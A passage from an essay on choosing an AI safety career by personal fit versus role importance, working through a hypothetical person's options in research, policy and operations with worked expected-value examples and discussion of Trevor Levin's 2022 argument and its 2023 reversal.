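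Success also brings contacts, money and a reputation, which a person can later use for something more important. Karnofsky points out that AI companies want impressive people on their boards, and that many of those people made their names outside AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to promote nuclear energy. But these examples include only people for whom the move worked, so they don't show how often it does.

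Even so, later opportunities can change the calculation. Suppose Ruth's fit is 1.5 in operations and 1 in research, and half the value of an average operations job comes from the opportunities it leads to. If an average research job leads to equally valuable opportunities, its direct results must be worth twice as much as those of an average operations job before she should choose research. If she ignored later opportunities, the figure would be 1.5 times. The effect is smaller if she expects only a few years in which her work can matter, or if research leads to more opportunities than operations does.

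### Starting with the most important role

Trevor Levin, writing as tlevin (2022), argues the opposite in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*. (EAs are members of the effective altruism movement.) He says that people can't know whether they would be very good at a job until they try it, and that careers seem to differ enormously in impact. He concludes that people should work down a list of jobs they might be very good at, beginning with the one where success would do the most good.

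In 2022 he ranked technical safety research first. He estimated that only 100 to 200 people did it full-time, and he argued that policy, operations and recruitment are useful only if researchers eventually solve the technical problems. The second reason is weak, because a job can be indispensable even when one more person doing it would add little, as with payroll.

He also sets a high standard for ruling research out. Having hated a long project because it gave little feedback is good evidence, but thinking of oneself as a "people person" is not. He thinks someone who studied reasonably hard for the SAT, an American university admissions test, and still scored below 700 in mathematics (about the 90th percentile) should probably skip research. By the same standard, tlevin found his own reasons for going into policy insufficient. He was interested in it, wrote and spoke well, and was an American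 citizen. Rapid promotion in a competitive policy job would have been a better reason.

This strictness is meant to counter a bias. People like work that makes them look good beside their peers. Newcomers may give up on research because researchers seem much cleverer, even though part of the difference is vocabulary they could learn in a couple of weeks. It would also be a suspicious coincidence if the job Ruth enjoys most did the most good. However, in a field that admires researchers, she could just as easily overrate her fit for research.

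His advice to try research for a few months is easier to defend than his ranking. Suppose Ruth has a fit of 1.5 for operations. In research, she has a 10% chance of a fit of 7 and a 90% chance of a fit of 0.5, which gives an expected fit of 1.15. If the roles are equally important and she has to commit now, she should choose operations. But if a trial showed her exactly how good a researcher she would be, she would choose research only if her fit was 7, and her expected output would be

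0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.05

A much less accurate trial would still help. If it detected her talent only half the time when she had it, and gave a false positive 10% of the time when she didn't, her expected output would be about 1.7, or 12% more than if she went straight into operations.

The trial also takes time. tlevin estimates that starting a policy career a year later reduces its lifetime impact by 10% to 20%. Todd replied that the loss is closer to 6.6%, assuming a 5% chance each year that AI makes all later work irrelevant, and output that grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. By these estimates, a three-month trial reduces lifetime impact by roughly 2% to 5%, less than the 12% gain.

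This argument for a trial works even if research is no more important than operations, but it depends on research output being very unequal, because otherwise a trial could not reveal a large advantage. A trial of routine operations work would reveal much less. 80,000 Hours also recommends trials, starting with a few hours of reading and conversation, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree. An appendix to tlevin's post suggests starting even faster, by spending six hours on an open problem in the field. If those are among the worst hours of Ruth's week, research may not be for her, though some people who dislike that problem enjoy others.

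He is less certain how good a researcher has to be. Some people in the field think that only a handful of geniuses can make the necessary breakthroughs, so even someone at the 99th percentile would contribute almost nothing. Others, including people at Anthropic and Redwood Research, think that very good engineers and experimenters matter too. If only geniuses count, a few people's research is extremely important and everyone else's is nearly worthless, so Ruth can infer little about what she would achieve from the average importance of research.

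### A ranking that changed within a year

In May 2023, less than a year after publishing the post, tlevin withdrew its conclusion. Governance now seemed more tractable to him, and technical research less so. He thought most people starting out should work on AI governance, through research, policy jobs or advocacy, unless they had exceptional research talent or a very strong fit for something else. He still thought people should pick the most important thing and rule it out only if they have good reason to think differences in fit outweigh the large differences in importance.

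His change of mind doesn't refute that principle. Anyone who starts from importance should change her answer when the evidence about importance changes, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had meanwhile drawn far more political attention to AI. Someone who followed the original advice would have lost only a few months before moving to policy. (Those months might not have been good preparation, because a commenter had persuaded tlevin that people aiming for applied policy work should rarely spend months on technical training.)

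But it suggests that rankings are unreliable. If someone believed in 2022 that research was ten times as important as governance, and by May 2023 thought governance was more important, her estimate of the ratio fell by more than a factor of ten in eleven months. Either the first estimate was badly wrong or the importance of the roles changed very quickly. Both are equally bad for someone who needs five years of training, because the ranking may have changed again by the time she finishes.

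So tlevin's reversal is little reason for Ruth to stop using importance to decide what to try first. It is a stronger reason not to spend years in a job that suits her badly just because that job currently ranks highest. She expects to be good at policy and average at research, so under the 2023 ranking both approaches favour policy, which resolves part of her dilemma.

### Whether the best work is much better

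Choosing by fit makes sense only if people differ a lot in what they contribute. Some readers of Daniel and Todd's review doubted this, because much of the evidence comes from markets where most people choose the same product. An author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times as long as the list's median author may be only slightly more talented and have a slightly better marketing team. One reader asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much to support a scientist with 1,000 times as many citations. The funder should not do so if the next-best scientist's work is nearly as good.

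Defenders of the premise can reply that people who want to do good care about results, regardless of whether talent or a favourable market produced them. But the value of a result depends on how much worse the next-best option would have been, as with the methods for detecting deceptive answers.

The objection applies to safety techniques, which any number of developers can copy, but much less to operations, because one operations manager can't work for every organisation. If she does 50% more useful work than the alternative candidate would, her organisation gets that extra work, and a better manager elsewhere can't supply it.

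This weakens the case for keeping a star researcher in research because of her citations, but hardly affects the case for an excellent operations manager. It doesn't strengthen the case for average researchers either. If every developer adopts the best technique, someone who works on the same problem and produces the fifth-best technique adds almost nothing, unless the leading researchers build on her work. Ruth would probably do more good by working on a question that no stronger researcher is studying.

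### People who are not outliers

Very unequal output can be discouraging, because most people produce less than the average. Selection makes this worse by repeatedly putting able people in groups where they are only in the middle. The best mathematician at a school may be ordinary at university, and the best at university may be ordinary among professors.

Being far behind the leaders doesn't always make a person's work less valuable. A donor who pays to treat 100 children for parasitic worms does the same good whether or not a richer donor treats 100,000 others. But a scientist's work on a malaria vaccine loses most of its value if another team finishes first. Operations work is more like the donation, while research on a crowded problem is more like the vaccine project. So is policy work if several groups are already pressing for the same clause in a bill.

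80,000 Hours says that in the most unequal fields, a person can roughly ignore middling outcomes and consider only her chance of outstanding success. That goes too far for fields like physics, where an ordinary researcher's work still counts. Physicists outside the top 10% have about two-thirds of the citations.

In more unequal work, a career can be a good bet even if it will probably fail. Suppose 100 people each take a job with a 5% chance of producing 50 units of good and a 95% chance of producing nothing. Together they can expect to produce 250 units, compared with 200 if each had taken a safe job that produces 2. But about 95 of them would have done more good in the safe job, and someone who takes such a bet needs to be able to accept being one of them.

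Whether a person can keep going also depends on how the work feels. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a software developer who felt only adequate at the job but found it "extremely nice to feel good at something again" while studying policy. Enjoying a degree is weak evidence of fit for a policy job, but people who feel competent are more likely to stay long enough to become good. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours almost never encourages anyone to pursue a career they dislike. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that joining a community that cares about impact will predictably make people's lives worse if they force themselves into jobs they hate.

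### How much roles differ in importance

tlevin thinks careers differ enormously in impact, and Ngo thinks fit outweighs most of that difference, but neither view is based on measurements. Ruth's estimate of importance is also a forecast, so she should discount it for error, as she does her estimate of fit. The table shows how much of an estimated difference in importance she should expect to be real. It assumes that without her estimates she would expect the roles to be equally important, and that her estimates vary across roles as much as their true importance does.

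| Estimated importance of research, as a multiple of the other role | If such estimates correlate with the truth at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 11 |

Nobody knows which column is right. The choice of column makes little difference for routine operations, because even a forecast at the 99th percentile gives Ruth a fit of only about 1.3. If she thinks research is ten times as important, she should choose research even in the first column. The choice between policy and research is closer, because the same forecast could give her a fit of 2.1 in policy if output there is as unequal as citations. With a correlation of 0.4, she should choose policy if she thinks research is three times as important, and research if she thinks it is ten times as important.

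An outstanding researcher who is considering policy has a stronger reason to stay in research. With a good track record, her fit could be about 3.4, so an estimate that policy is ten times as important should persuade her to switch only if such estimates correlate with the truth at more than about 0.5. For someone choosing between research and engineering, the true difference in importance is probably smaller, since the two jobs often contribute to the same experiments. Even a slight difference in fit can then decide the choice.

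### How well people can forecast their fit

The less reliably Ruth can forecast her fit, the stronger the case for choosing by importance, because a forecast with no predictive value leaves her with an expected fit of 1 in every role. Yet 80,000 Hours recommends choosing by fit, even though it stresses that the best selection tests predict performance badly. Its advice is consistent only because it also recommends getting better evidence by trying the work, applying for jobs and averaging the predictions of at least five experts.

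Engineers can get evidence about their fit soonest, because a few short work trials reveal a lot about their speed, so they can reasonably choose roles based on fit early on. Researchers wait longer for feedback, so Ruth would have to rely more on importance at first and give fit more weight as her results come in.

Karnofsky says that after a newcomer has spent a year in government, her colleagues can probably tell her whether she is advancing at a good rate. But she could meet the institution's standards for promotion without improving any law. In routine operations, a manager soon sees whether the work is good, but workers differ too little for a better forecast of their performance to change the decision much.

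### How specific skills are

According to tlevin, people who could become really good at policy or philosophy tend to be generally good thinkers, which gives them some chance of contributing to research. If general ability matters that much, people who are good at either policy or research will tend to be good at the other, and they should usually choose between the two by importance. Fit should count for more in a choice between research and operations, which share fewer skills.

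A wrong choice also does more harm when the skills it builds are specific. If Ruth spent five years learning to study the inner workings of AI models and the ranking then changed again, much of what she had learned would be of little use in a ministry. A policy specialist has a similar problem if her contacts are all in one government. Engineers and operations managers face less of this risk because research groups, companies and public bodies all need them. If Ruth distrusts the current ranking, she has a reason to prefer one of those jobs to an equally promising one with narrower skills.
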